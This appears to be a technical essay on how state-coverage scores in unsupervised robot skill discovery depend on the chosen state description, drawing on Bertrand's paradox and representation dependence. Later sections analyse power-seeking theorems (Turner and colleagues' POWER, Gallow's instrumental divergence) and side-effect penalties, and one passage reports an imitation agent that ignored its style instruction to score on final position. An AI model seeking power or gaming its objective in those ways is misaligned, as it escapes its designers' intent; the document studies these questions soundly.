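Papers that measure coverage by floor position still count it in different ways. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2026) extends METRA with knowledge of symmetry, so that an Ant that has learned to walk north can reuse the skill to walk east. The paper reports the share of grid cells visited, and for the Ant it counts only a square from −30 to 30 on each axis, to leave out "irrelevant areas". This limit comes from the later task, where each new goal lies at most 7.5 units away along either axis. Four goals in a row, as in METRA's version of the task, can take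 the robot 30 units from its start along an axis.

| Work and environment | What the agent was rewarded for | What the researchers scored | Cells and region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazan and colleagues, Ant | Even visits over floor position and five random combinations of the other variables | Entropy, and distinct floor positions | Floor cells 1.5 wide, from −12 to 12 |
| METRA, Ant | Temporal distance covered in a two-number embedding | Floor cells entered | 1 × 1, no border |
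| METRA, Kitchen | Temporal distance, learned from images | Tasks completed | Six predefined tasks |
| Tam and colleagues, City | New captions or image features | Map squares entered | 32 × 32 squares, each about 8.4 m wide |
| GenDa, most robots | Temporal distance | Floor cells entered | 1 × 1 |
| GenDa, Fish | Temporal distance | Cells in three dimensions | 0.01 on each side |
| Chang and colleagues, Ant | Temporal distance, with rotations built in | Share of floor cells entered | −30 to 30 on each axis |

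Counting only the cells inside a border can change which robot has the higher coverage. Suppose one robot makes long straight runs that enter 1,200 cells, half of them outside the square, and another enters 900 cells, all inside it. The first robot covers more cells in total, but only 600 inside the square, compared with the second robot's 900. Chang and colleagues at least derive their border from the tasks they have in mind, so a reader with other tasks can see why it might not suit them.

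Leaving out the border creates a different problem, because it favors distance traveled over new ways of moving. Rho and colleagues point out that a robot's joint angles have limits, whereas its position on an open floor has none. If a designer adds position to the state, METRA can therefore keep raising its reward by sending each skill in a different direction, regardless of how the robot moves its limbs. A count of floor cells without a border has the same bias, since it increases with each further unit of travel but not with a new way of moving. Some useful movements, such as shaking hands, hardly move the robot at all.

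Cell width matters most when robots differ in size or in how far they travel. For GenDa, the 2026 successor to METRA that hides position from the policy, Park and colleagues use floor cells of width 1 for most robots but cubes of width 0.01 for a simulated fish. A fish that drifted by 0.05 in each direction could enter about 125 of these cubes, but it would probably stay in a single cube of width 1. Small cells may be the only way to detect any movement in a robot that travels so little, but the fish's total cannot be compared with a humanoid's, and part of it may come from wobbling in place.

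Researchers must also decide which runs to pool. METRA's evaluation used three versions of its count:

- the 48 runs of the current policy, each with a randomly drawn skill;
- the latest 100,000 training runs;
- every training run so far.

The last version favours exploration methods, which may visit different places at different stages of training without ever learning to return to all of them. Park and colleagues used it to compare METRA with those methods on the moving robots, and METRA still scored higher in most environments, which makes the result on floor coverage more convincing.

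Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, show that pooling visits across runs can hide poor coverage within individual runs. In their example, an agent starts between two rooms and has just enough time to go through both. A policy that looks only at the current state can't remember which room the agent has already visited, so the best it can do is choose either room with equal probability each time the agent is in the middle. The two rooms get equal time over many runs, but in half of the runs the agent goes through the same room twice.

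If we count just the two rooms, the pooled visits have an entropy of 1 bit, but the entropy within a single run averages half a bit. An agent with a memory can get 1 bit on both measures by going left first and right second. Mutti and colleagues prove that the average within runs can never exceed the pooled value, and that finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. The pooled value matters to someone building a large data set from many runs, while someone who sends a robot into a damaged building once needs good coverage from that one run.

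### Floors that show the robot where it is

The colour gradients on the floors of METRA's image-based walking tasks also affect the score. The agent isn't told that position is important, but the colours let it see the coordinates used to score it. Every method in the comparison had this help, so the comparison was fair in that respect, but it doesn't show how the methods would do on an ordinary grey floor.

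Chang and colleagues repainted the floor for their Quadruped, a four-legged robot that learns from images. The colours change with distance from the origin, so the scene stays consistent when mirrored. A patch of colour shows how far away the origin is, but the robot has to infer the origin's direction from how the colours change across the image.

The GenDa experiments show how heavily a coverage score can depend on colour. Park and colleagues trained two versions of their agent on the Quadruped, one with the component that discourages the policy from relying on position and one without it. They then changed the colours without retraining.

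| Floor during the test | Cells entered, full GenDa | Cells entered, without the component |
|---|---|---|
| Original colours | 331 | 335 |
| Solid colours | 268 | 137 |
| Other gradients | 206 | 78 |

On the original floor, the two versions are nearly equal. On the other gradients, the full version keeps 62% of its coverage and the reduced version keeps 23%. The floor's shape and the robot's body stay the same throughout, so the original score alone would not have shown the large difference in what the two agents had learned.

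Moving the starting point had a similar effect on a Quadruped that received body readings instead of images. A controller using METRA's skills reached randomly placed goals in 81% of episodes from the usual starting point and in 4% from random ones. With GenDa's skills, the rates were 78% and 35%. GenDa without its extra component also covered a lot of floor during pretraining but struggled from random starting points. The GenDa paper concludes that wide coverage is necessary for reusable skills but not sufficient. Its evidence that coverage is not sufficient is stronger than its evidence that coverage is necessary, because a gripper that handles objects on a table may need hardly any floor coverage. The paper itself says that rewarding large temporal distances encourages sweeping movements and hinders the small ones that precise manipulation requires.

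### What a reader needs in order to judge a score

The easiest improvement would be to score the same runs in several sets of coordinates. This takes no further training, because a simulator can record joint angles and object positions as well as the robot's position on the floor. A sensible minimum would be floor cells and posture cells for a walking robot, and the positions of movable objects for an arm. Researchers should choose the sets before they see the results, because a long enough list will nearly always include one that makes the new method look good.

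Some papers already do part of this. For the Ant, Hazan and colleagues reported both the entropy over their reduced set of seven variables and the number of distinct floor positions, averaged over 20 repetitions. Seo and colleagues trained their one-legged robot from images and measured its entropy in body readings that it had never received. In their simulated house, Tam and colleagues recorded task performance and how soon agents began to look at and hold objects. Nearly all the agents with language-based bonuses began doing so within 40,000 learning updates, while those with the standard version of one of the bonuses took at least 60,000.

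A reader also needs to know the cell width, the region and the rule for pooling runs, and ideally how the agents rank at a second cell width. The METRA paper gives the cell width and the pooling rule in detail, and the GenDa paper gives the cell width for each kind of robot. If two agents swap ranks when the cell width is halved, as the runner and the gymnast do, neither has a clear lead in coverage.

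Later tasks are the best check on a coverage result, provided they aren't defined in the same coordinates as the coverage score. Chang and colleagues report that their method beats METRA on later tasks as well as on coverage, but those tasks again consist of reaching points on the floor. GenDa's changed starting points and mazes are harder tests, but they also involve reaching a place.

Rho and colleagues moved further away from floor position by comparing their humanoid's movements with 20 recordings of people. They measured the average distance between corresponding body parts and used a statistical measure of how closely the movements resembled the recorded ones overall. Choosing the recordings is as much a human judgement as choosing floor cells, but these measures assess resemblance to human movement rather than floor coverage. METRA and DIAYN, which learned without the recordings, produced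 nothing that closely resembled them.

They then tested humanoids on reaching goals in an arena 20 metres on each side, and some tests also required sidestepping or moving backwards. CALM, a method that learns by imitation, became good at reaching the goals, and at first it succeeded more often than their own method. But it came to ignore the instruction about style and ran forwards, so it had done the task only if judged by the humanoid's final position.

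## Is there a neutral way to decide which states count as different?

A neutral rule for picking the right list of states would remove the need to choose between floor cells and posture cells. Philosophers and statisticians have long looked for such a rule in probability theory, where giving unknown outcomes equal probabilities raises the same difficulty as visiting all states equally often. They have found rules that work in particular cases, but they have also proved that no rule can draw substantial conclusions from a bare list of possibilities and still give the same answer however someone draws up the list.

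### Equal probabilities for equal ignorance

Under the principle of indifference, which John Maynard Keynes named, we should give alternatives equal probabilities if we know of no reason to favour any of them. If we have no reason to think a die favours any face, we give each face a probability of 1/6. An agent that maximises Shannon entropy likewise divides its time equally among the listed states, as far as the dynamics allow.

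In 1889, the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a problem that makes trouble for the principle. Draw a chord, a straight line joining two points on a circle, at random. What is the probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle? Each side of the triangle is half a radius from the centre, so a chord is longer than the side exactly when it passes closer to the centre than that. The answer depends on what we spread evenly:

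- If we spread the two endpoints evenly around the circumference, we can place the triangle with one corner at the first endpoint. Its corners cut the circumference into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer only if it ends on the far arc. The probability is 1/3.
- If we spread the chord's distance from the centre evenly between zero and one radius, half of that range gives longer chords. The probability is 1/2.
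- If we spread the chord's midpoint evenly over the area of the circle, it must fall inside a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

Bertrand and the later writers discuss probabilities, and this report extends their arguments to robots. Suppose a robot crosses a round room at constant speed, in straight lines from wall to wall, and its designer wants it to take all these paths equally often. Each way of choosing a chord gives the robot a different instruction.

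| What the robot spreads evenly | Paths longer than the triangle's side | Paths within a tenth of a radius of the centre | Time per square metre at the centre, relative to the whole floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoints | 1/3 | 6% | 0.79 |
| Distance from the centre | 1/2 | 10% | 1.00 |
| Midpoints | 1/4 | 1% | 0 |

The robot that spreads its midpoints evenly almost never crosses the middle of the room. The midpoint works like an encoder that maps all paths through the exact centre to one point, and paths that pass close to the centre to points near it. Shackel (2007), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, rejects the midpoint method for a related reason, which is that it represents all the diameters by one point although together they cover the whole disc. Exact diameters have probability zero under the other methods too, so the 1% in the table gives a robot's designer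 a better reason to avoid midpoints.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen posed the same difficulty with a factory that, like the cube-cutting machine in the earlier example, makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. Schwarz's *Simplicity and indifference* explains that the next cube has a side under 1 cm with probability 1/2 if we treat all side lengths as equally likely, and 1/8 if we treat all volumes as equally likely. If we use the area of a face, which runs from 0 to 4 square centimetres, the probability is 1/4. An order to make all cubes equally often therefore has three readings. In a batch of 800, the machine could follow it by cutting 400, 200 or 100 cubes with sides under 1 cm, depending on whether the order refers to side length, face area or volume.

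### Can symmetry single out one answer?

Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, argues that Bertrand's question has a unique answer after all. The question doesn't specify the size or position of the circle, so a definite answer cannot depend on either. Jaynes imagines tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor and asks how often the midpoint of a chord falls at distance r from the centre. If the answer must be the same for a large circle and a smaller one inside it, the density of midpoints per unit of area must be proportional to

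r^(q−2)

for some positive number q. The probability of a longer chord is then 1/2^q. Even endpoints don't fit this formula, so the requirement rules out 1/3. Even distances correspond to q = 1 and even midpoints to q = 2, so 1/2 and 1/4 both survive.

Jaynes then moves the circle slightly to one side while the straws fall in the same way. The distribution of chords stays the same only if q = 1, which gives the answer 1/2. The robot table shows why q = 2 fails. Straws with evenly spread midpoints leave a gap around the centre of one circle, and that gap is off-centre in a second circle slightly to the side.

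Jaynes and a colleague tested the result by tossing broom straws onto a circle five inches across, and 128 successful tosses agreed with the prediction. Jaynes explains that the test was likely to succeed because any other distribution would differ from one circle to the next, and a person who cannot reliably hit a given circle cannot toss straws in a way that treats neighbouring circles differently.

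Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, objects that the answer came from throwing straws rather than from the symmetries. Suppose we instead throw a dart with a straw that swivels around it, then turn the straw until the dart marks the midpoint of the chord. If we now move the circle, the dart stays where it landed and the chord changes. If the distribution must be the same before and after the move, the midpoints are spread evenly over the circle's area, and the probability is 1/4. Spinning a needle once to pick a point on the circumference and again to pick a direction gives 1/3. Drory derives all three answers from the same symmetries: rotation, change of size and change of position. In each case, what the symmetries require depends on the procedure for choosing a chord.

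Drory also ran an experiment in which he stood a thin stick on the edge of a circle and let it fall 700 times. It fell across the circle 363 times and made a longer chord in 123 of those cases, or 34%. This is close to the 1/3 that the symmetries predict for this procedure. The two experiments don't conflict, because they test different ways of making chords. Drory still finds Jaynes's method useful for working out a distribution once someone has chosen the procedure.

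Shackel makes a similar point without formal machinery. Bertrand asked about chords of a circle, and nothing in that question links a chord of one circle to the chord that the same line makes in another. Jaynes's straws create this link, so he answered a narrower question. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2014), in *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox*, disagree that the general question is hopeless. They also get 1/2, but they make the question precise in a different way from Jaynes, so the agreement on the number does not settle which question Bertrand asked.

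Shackel shows that applying indifference to the methods themselves raises the same problem again. Averaging the three answers gives 13/36, or about 0.36, but there are infinitely many ways to choose a chord, and giving them all equal weight requires a further choice of what to spread evenly. He concludes that the paradox still refutes the principle in its general form. In a 2024 book, also called *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, he proposes a principled limit on where indifference applies.

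### Which symmetries does an environment have?

An agent's designer knows more than Bertrand's reader does, because the environment has definite transition probabilities. A symmetry is a rearrangement of the states and actions that leaves all those probabilities unchanged. If a symmetry exchanges two states, the dynamics give no reason to treat them differently, so a reference measure that respects the dynamics must give them equal weight.

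This completely settles the question for the four-cell floor. A quarter turn takes A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, and clockwise moves stay clockwise. All four cells must therefore count equally, so the cycler's perfect score is justified.

Suppose cell A is slippery, so that moves out of it sometimes fail. The quarter turn is no longer a symmetry, because it maps A to a cell that isn't slippery. The only symmetry left is the reflection that swaps B with D and clockwise with anticlockwise. It requires B and D to have equal weight but doesn't determine how A compares with C, or how either compares with B. If the designer doesn't allow symmetries to swap the two actions, the reflection is ruled out too.

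Most environments resemble the slippery floor, but a wheeled robot on an unlimited level floor has many symmetries, since every place and every heading is equivalent to every other. Together, these symmetries determine the reference measure for position and heading, up to a constant factor that doesn't affect rankings. Equal floor areas count equally, and so do equal angles. *Defusing Bertrand's paradox* (Gyenis and Rédei, 2015) describes the principle of indifference as the use of the measure that a group of symmetries determines (the Haar measure). It interprets Bertrand's paradox as a proof that relabelling the possibilities need not preserve that measure. Once the floor has walls and a charging point, however, places are no longer all equivalent, because the robot can tell them apart by what happens there. No symmetry exchanges a place with a posture either, so the runner and the gymnast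 remain as hard to compare as before.

Symmetry also doesn't determine when to split a state. In the earlier example of two rooms and a random dial, the eight readings are interchangeable, but no symmetry swaps a reading with the empty room. Dividing the time equally between the rooms therefore respects every symmetry, and so does spending 8/9 of it in the room with the dial.

Drory's objection is somewhat weaker for robots, because a robot's body and commands often determine how it picks a path. Suppose a vacuum cleaner in the round room turns to a random angle whenever it reaches the wall. If all angles are equally likely, then, as with the spinning needle, 1/3 of its paths are longer than the triangle's side, and it spends too much time near the wall. If it instead chooses each direction with probability proportional to the cosine of the angle between that direction and the line to the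 centre, its paths have evenly spread distances from the centre and it cleans the floor evenly. The apparatus determines which behaviours are available, but not which of them counts as even.

### What a rule must give up to be independent of the description

Halpern and Koller (2004), in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, study whether a rule for drawing conclusions can give the same answers under every reasonable description. They start with an object we know nothing about. If our language has only the word "colorful", maximum entropy gives a probability of 1/2 that the object is colorful. If it instead has the words "red", "blue" and "green", each of which may or may not apply, there are eight equally likely combinations. At least one color applies in seven of them, so the probability that the object is colorful rises to 7/8.

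The same numbers arise for a robot that can set a panel of three lamps to any pattern. It maximises entropy by keeping at least one lamp on half the time if the designer records only "lit" or "dark", and 7/8 of the time if the designer records each lamp separately.

In their other example, we learn only that half of all birds fly. With the words "bird" and "flies", there are four possibilities, including things that fly but are not birds, and maximum entropy gives a probability of 1/2 that an object is a bird. With the words "bird" and "flying bird", there are only three possibilities, because a flying bird must be a bird. Two of the three are birds, so the probability becomes 2/3. Both vocabularies express the given information equally well, but the second doesn't distinguish non-birds that fly from those that don't, so non-birds count as one possibility instead of two.

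Halpern and Koller make the question precise by defining a translation from one description to another. It must preserve "and", "or" and "not", and it must not add information, for example by making a possible situation impossible. A rule is representation independent if its conclusions still hold after every such translation. Halpern and Koller prove that when the information contains no probabilities, a representation-independent rule supports essentially no conclusions beyond those that follow logically. If the information implies that something is true, its probability is 1, and if the information rules it out, its probability is 0. Otherwise, the most the rule can add is that the probability lies strictly between 0 and 1.

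Suppose a rule, given no information about an object, assigns "colorful" a probability α strictly between 0 and 1, and translating into a more detailed description must preserve that probability. Let the detailed description have four exclusive possibilities: red, blue, green and colorless. We can translate "colorful" as "red" and "not colorful" as the other three, so red must have probability α. By the same reasoning, so must blue and green, which gives "red, blue or green" a probability of 3α. But we can also translate "colorful" as "red, blue or green", which must then have probability α. Since α is not zero, 3α cannot equal α, so no such rule exists.

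If the information does include probabilities, a representation-independent rule can go beyond logic, but the example Halpern and Koller construct is undesirable because it infers a probability of at least 1/3 from a probability of at least 1/4. They also prove that no representation-independent rule can assume by default that unrelated facts are independent, an assumption people make whenever they ignore irrelevant information.

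The short argument relies only on the fact that probabilities add up, so it also applies to shares of an agent's time, which add up too. No rule can use only a list of states to assign each group a definite share of the agent's time and keep that share the same however finely the designer divides the groups. The methods that avoid this conclusion use more than the list. METRA uses information about which states can follow which, and state marginal matching uses a target written by a designer.

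Halpern and Koller propose a compromise. They think the choice of vocabulary carries information about the designer's assumptions, so they require a rule's conclusions to stay the same only under changes of description that the designer considers reasonable. Translating "colorful" as "red, blue or green" may be reasonable, while translating "red" as "sparrow" is not. Their rule starts from a set of prior distributions and adjusts them to new information by minimising relative entropy. They prove that its conclusions survive a given translation exactly when the priors on the two sides correspond. Maximum entropy starts from a single uniform prior, so its conclusions survive any translation that divides every possibility into the same number of finer ones. That is why a display visible from both rooms did no harm in the earlier example. A rule whose conclusions must survive *all* translations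 has to start from every prior that gives no possibility a probability of 0 or 1, and it then supports hardly any conclusions beyond those that follow by logic alone.

Their use of a set of priors suggests a way to compare policies without settling on one reference measure. A designer can state a range of acceptable references and call one policy better only if it scores higher under all of them. On the corridor, policy 1 covers the whole length and policy 2 covers only the right half. If the references are even within each half but differ in the weight they give to the left half, policy 1 scores higher whenever this weight exceeds 20%. A designer who would accept any weight from 30% to 70% can therefore call policy 1 better. One who would accept any weight from 10% to 90% can't rank the two policies, which is appropriate if the designer doesn't know how much the left half matters.

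### Maximum entropy as a safe bet

*Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through* (Grünwald, 2000) defends maximum entropy without assuming that all possibilities are equally likely. It presents maximum entropy as a strategy in a game. Nature picks a probability distribution consistent with what the player knows. The player then picks their own distribution and suffers a loss that grows with the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The maximum entropy distribution has the smallest worst-case expected loss. Its expected loss is also the same whichever permitted distribution nature picks, so the player knows in advance how well the strategy will do on average, even if the distribution is wrong.

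In one version of the game, a gambler repeatedly divides all their capital among lottery tickets. Suppose there are three outcomes, and a ticket costing 1 pays 3 if its outcome occurs. A gambler who puts a third of the capital on each outcome always gets back the original amount. If the gambler puts half on outcome 1 and a quarter on each of the others, the capital grows by half when outcome 1 occurs and shrinks by a quarter when it doesn't. Nature could make outcome 1 impossible, so the even split is the safe choice.

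Grünwald then introduces Mrs. Y, who can distinguish outcome 1 from the other two but cannot tell outcomes 2 and 3 apart. If both of her tickets pay 2, her safe bet on outcome 1 is half her capital, which differs from the first gambler's 1/3 only because the odds have changed. If her ticket for outcome 1 pays 3 and her ticket for "2 or 3" pays 1.5, her safe bet is one third on outcome 1 and two thirds on "2 or 3", which matches the first gambler's. Grünwald proves that maximum entropy gives the same answers under every suitable change of description if the odds change along with it.

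The odds serve as a reference measure. The game takes them as given, along with the list of outcomes one can bet on and a logarithmic loss. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, Shackel and Rowbottom find that maximum entropy handles the chord problem no better than the principle of indifference does, and that it creates a further paradox.

The worst-case argument for pretraining, in which an opponent picks the task, has the same structure. The safest way for the agent to divide its time depends on which tasks the opponent can pick. With the lamp panel, if the opponent can demand any particular pattern, it is safest to keep at least one lamp lit 7/8 of the time. If the opponent can demand only "lit" or "dark", the safest share is 1/2. Choosing a list of states therefore means making an assumption about which tasks are possible, and a designer who has thought about the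 tasks has a reason to prefer one list to another.

Grünwald offers a partial remedy along these lines. If no measure is available, we can choose one that is uniform over the quantities in which our information is expressed, and use the result only to predict things that those quantities determine. Finer details in the description then make no difference. For other predictions, he recommends against using maximum entropy unless background knowledge supplies a measure. Similarly, a designer who knows that every later task will concern whether the panel is lit can spread the robot's time evenly over "lit" and "dark" and ignore the individual lamps. If a later task does require the red lamp, the robot may be poorly prepared for it.

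### Beliefs can contradict each other, behaviours cannot

The old debate about indifference concerns what to believe, while a coverage objective specifies what an agent should do. This difference affects how much of the debate applies to coverage objectives. None of the works on indifference cited here makes this comparison.

Someone who believes that the next cube has a side under 1 cm with probability 1/2, and also with probability 1/8, holds contradictory beliefs. They would pay 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the cube is that small, then sell the same ticket for 12.5 cents, losing 37.5 cents whatever size the cube is. But two machines can each follow their own instructions without contradiction, even if one cuts half its cubes that small and the other cuts an eighth. Bertrand's paradox refutes a principle that was supposed to give one correct answer, but a training objective doesn't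 have to do that.

Evidence also bears on the two cases differently. Jaynes warned that being unable to say which of two events is likelier does not make them happen equally often. A coverage agent can make the frequencies equal, because it is trained to do so. Tossing straws can show that a predicted distribution is wrong. A coverage objective is an instruction, so experiments cannot show that it is false, only how well the resulting behaviour prepares the agent for particular tasks.

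Halpern and Koller imagine two agents that have different sensors and have not yet observed anything. They find it unreasonable for the agents to reach different conclusions about the distance to a tree merely because their sensors give them different vocabularies. It is less strange for a robot with a thermometer to explore hot and cold places while a robot with a colour camera looks for unfamiliar colours. The robots can learn different things, so it may be useful for them to go to different places. A designer could still object if replacing a robot's sensor changed where it went even though its future tasks had stayed the same.

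Behaviours can also be combined with limited loss. Suppose the cube-cutting machine follows each of its three instructions a third of the time, so that 29% of its cubes have sides under 1 cm. If the difficulty of adapting to an order is the relative entropy of the required cubes from the machine's usual ones, as in the argument for pretraining, then it is never more than log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, greater for this machine than for a machine devoted to any one of the instructions. This is because the combined machine makes every kind of cube at least a third as often as each specialised machine does. With k equally weighted descriptions, the limit is log₂ k. Somebody still has to choose the descriptions and their weights. Shackel considers the resulting regress fatal to the principle of indifference, which was supposed to need only ignorance, but a designer can end the regress by making a choice.

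Van Fraassen's reply to those who want the missing details filled in applies to state-coverage objectives. As Shackel reports it, the principle of indifference was meant to turn an incompletely described problem into a definite one, so it serves no purpose if someone has to tell us what to spread probability evenly over. Likewise, an objective that needs a designer to supply the states still depends on assumptions about tasks, even though it may have no task reward.

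The contradiction comes back when people use coverage to describe an agent instead of training one. A designer can tell one robot to spread its visits evenly over x and another to spread its visits evenly over y without contradiction. But the claim "policy 1 spreads its visits more widely than policy 2", judged by entropy, is true in x and false in y. It has no definite truth value until someone names the coordinate, just as Bertrand's question has no definite answer until someone specifies how to choose the chord.

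## Does covering more states mean having more options?

Coverage describes what an agent did, not the options it had. High coverage is still good evidence that the agent can reach many states, whatever its purposes. The reverse doesn't hold, because an agent may visit few of the states it can reach. The number of reachable states also depends on the list of states as much as the entropy does.

### What a high entropy proves

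A policy can visit only states that it can reach. If N states are reachable from where the runs start, all of the agent's visits fall on those N states, so

H(d_π) ≤ log₂ N, or equivalently N ≥ 2^H

A robot with a state entropy of 6 bits must have at least 64 states within reach. This bound holds for every policy, even a badly trained one. It also holds for entropy calculated from recorded visits, because that can't exceed the logarithm of the number of different states recorded. Estimates based on nearest-neighbour distances don't guarantee this bound, because they measure volumes in an embedding instead of counting states.

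An agent cannot always choose among the states it can reach. In the earlier example of an empty room and a room with a random dial, the robot can reach nine states but controls only which room it is in. The score also averages over many runs, so it is a poor measure of the options left later in a run, such as after a robot goes through a one-way door.

Having more options doesn't always mean covering more states, because an agent may not use them, like the lingerer on the four-cell floor. Even the highest entropy that any policy can achieve may be lower in an environment with more reachable states. Suppose a robot can't stand still, and its building has eight rooms that open off a central hall. It has to go back through the hall between rooms, so it spends half its time there, and its entropy is at most 1 + ½ × 3 = 2.5 bits. From that entropy we can infer only that at least six states are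 reachable, although there are nine. In another building with just six rooms, arranged in a ring, a robot that keeps circling has a higher entropy of log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits.

### Two doors

Suppose a robot has to choose between a courtyard and a storeroom, and it can never leave the one it enters. In the storeroom, it sets a dial once to one of eight positions. We don't know what the robot's task will be, so we draw a reward for each of the nine possible endings, independently and from the same continuous distribution. Each ending is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so the storeroom is the better choice with probability 8/9. If the designer's list of states leaves out the dial, there are only two endings, and the probability is 1/2.

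In the earlier example, the best policy also spent 8/9 of its time in the room with the dial. The fractions are the same because both calculations treat the nine listed states as interchangeable.

The assumption that the rewards are independent matters as much as the list. Most tasks that reward one dial position would probably reward the others about equally. If rewards are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.8 between any two dial positions, the storeroom door is better in about 68% of cases. At a correlation of 0.99, this falls to 54%. A designer can therefore record the dial and still get an answer close to 1/2, but must specify how similarly the tasks ahead will reward its eight positions.

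### POWER and its assumptions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, built a general theory on this kind of reasoning. They understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it by how well an agent could do, on average, if someone gave it a random reward function:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function drawn from a chosen distribution, and V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that the best policy for R collects from state s onwards. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

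If rewards are independent and evenly distributed between 0 and 1, the courtyard has a POWER of 1/2. The entrance to the storeroom has a POWER of 8/9, the expected value of the largest of eight draws. Without the dial on the list, the entrance's POWER also drops to 1/2.

Turner and colleagues point out that POWER is sensitive to the choice of distribution. For example, a distribution that always rewards one dead end gives that dead end the highest possible POWER. Their theorems therefore cover every way of shuffling rewards among the states, starting from any reward function or any distribution of reward functions. One option beats another for "most" reward functions if it does better under at least as many shuffles as it does worse.

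The two doors show how the proofs work. If a shuffle makes the courtyard strictly better than every dial position, swapping the courtyard's reward with that of position 1 produces a shuffle that makes the storeroom better. Different starting shuffles always produce different results, so the storeroom is better in at least as many shuffles as the courtyard. If the nine endings all have different rewards, the storeroom is better in eight of every nine shuffles. Similarly, in the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single dead end, while staying alive keeps thousands of lasting states within reach, so staying alive is better for most shuffles.

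The theorems need these assumptions about states and rewards:

- The list of states is finite, the agent always knows which state it is in, and it follows an optimal policy.
- The reward depends only on the state, and any state can have any value.
- All shuffles count equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers may be likelier to specify some of them than others.
- The futures behind one choice contain a copy of those behind the other, so that swapping some pairs of states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. A future here means the expected visits to each state under some policy.

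Their theorem about where agents end up also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited run, and that the endings being compared don't overlap with any others.

Independent rewards are not on this list, but shuffling has a similar effect. Suppose the dial doesn't affect the reward in any plausible task, so all eight positions always have the same reward. Swapping the courtyard's reward with that of position 1 then produces a task in which the dial does matter, which is not plausible. The proof no longer applies, and if the plausible tasks favour the courtyard as often as the storeroom, the doors tie.

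A different list can reverse the result. If the designer leaves out the dial but records which of 100 paving stones the robot stops on in the courtyard, the courtyard door leads to 100 endings and wins the vote. If the designer records both, the count is 100 endings against 8. All of these lists satisfy the assumptions, because neither the dial nor the paving stone affects what the robot can do next.

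A move that leads to more POWER isn't always better for most rewards, even when the list of states is fixed. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one move leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to a POWER of 2/3, but the second is optimal with probability 2/3. The first move keeps three endings within reach. The second allows only two of them but reaches them sooner, so it is better for an agent whose best ending is one of those two.

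They also question whether an agent has the power to do everything that some policy would achieve. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that a ticket buyer has the power to win. In their example, five endings are reachable, but two of them require finding a single action among an astronomically large number. With rewards evenly distributed between 0 and 1, an agent that knows how to reach only the other three has a POWER of 3/4 instead of 5/6. A learning agent's coverage is better in this respect than a theoretical count of reachable states, because it includes only states the agent has found.

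### Choice, chance and survival

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines an agent called Sia whose desires assign a random number to every possible world, and uses decision theory to ask which choices she is likely to prefer. In a one-off decision between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, however many outcomes each act might have. If chance sets the storeroom dial, for example, the robot compares the courtyard's reward with the average of eight others. As long as the rewards are symmetrically distributed, each door is better with probability 1/2. With random desires, the number of dial positions therefore matters only if the robot can choose among them, whereas it affects state entropy in either case.

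When Sia makes a series of decisions, Gallow does find a bias towards choices that leave her more choices later. In one example, she can take the day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's. Gallow stipulates that the possible worlds include only her choices and the prize she gets. Nearly all of her plans then begin with waiting, so she will very probably wait.

This bias can favour risking death. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and if she survives, she faces the same choice again. If she settles on a complete plan at the start, she is much more likely to play roulette, because most of the plans begin that way. If options are measured by counting later choices, another round of roulette counts as a gain.

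Gallow also objects to descriptions that leave out which act the agent chose, such as those used by Turner and colleagues. A real agent may care how it reaches an ending, so Gallow prefers worlds that also record the act. But if the state records every act, counting reachable states no longer distinguishes a free robot from a trapped one. Suppose the state includes a log of every button the robot has pressed, and the buttons keep working after it has locked itself in a cupboard. With two buttons, ten more presses can produce 1,024 different logs, whether the robot is inside or outside. *MDPs are not subjective*, an essay on the power-seeking theorems, discusses a similar objection, in which redescribing the states unrolls them into a regular tree and gives them all equal power.

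### Penalising lost states

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use reachable states to discourage damage. A robot that has to cross a room should not break a vase on the way, even if nobody mentioned the vase in its reward. One simple remedy penalises the robot when it can no longer get back to an earlier state. But this penalty reaches its maximum with any irreversible act, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. To make the penalty grow with the damage, Krakovna and colleagues add up the losses:

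penalty = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

The sum runs over all N states s. In the simplest version, R(x; s) is 1 if the agent can get from x to s and 0 if it can't. The current state is s_t, and s′ is a baseline, such as the state the agent would be in if it had done nothing at the last step.

They give an example with two vases, each intact or broken, which makes four states. Breaking one vase makes two of the four states unreachable, so the penalty is 1/2. We can extend the example by placing one vase on a stand that the robot can turn to eight positions. The table shows the penalty for breaking either vase while the other is intact.

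| What the list of states records | Breaking the vase on the stand | Breaking the other vase |
|---|---|---|
| Intact or broken | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Also which way the intact vase faces | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Instead, which of eight ways its shards lie | 0.11 | 0.50 |

(The last row assumes that the robot can rearrange the shards.) With the second list, a robot that has to break one of the vases would spare the one on the stand, but with the third it would break that one. The robot also weighs the size of the penalty against its task reward, so with the third list it may take a shortcut that breaks the vase on the stand.

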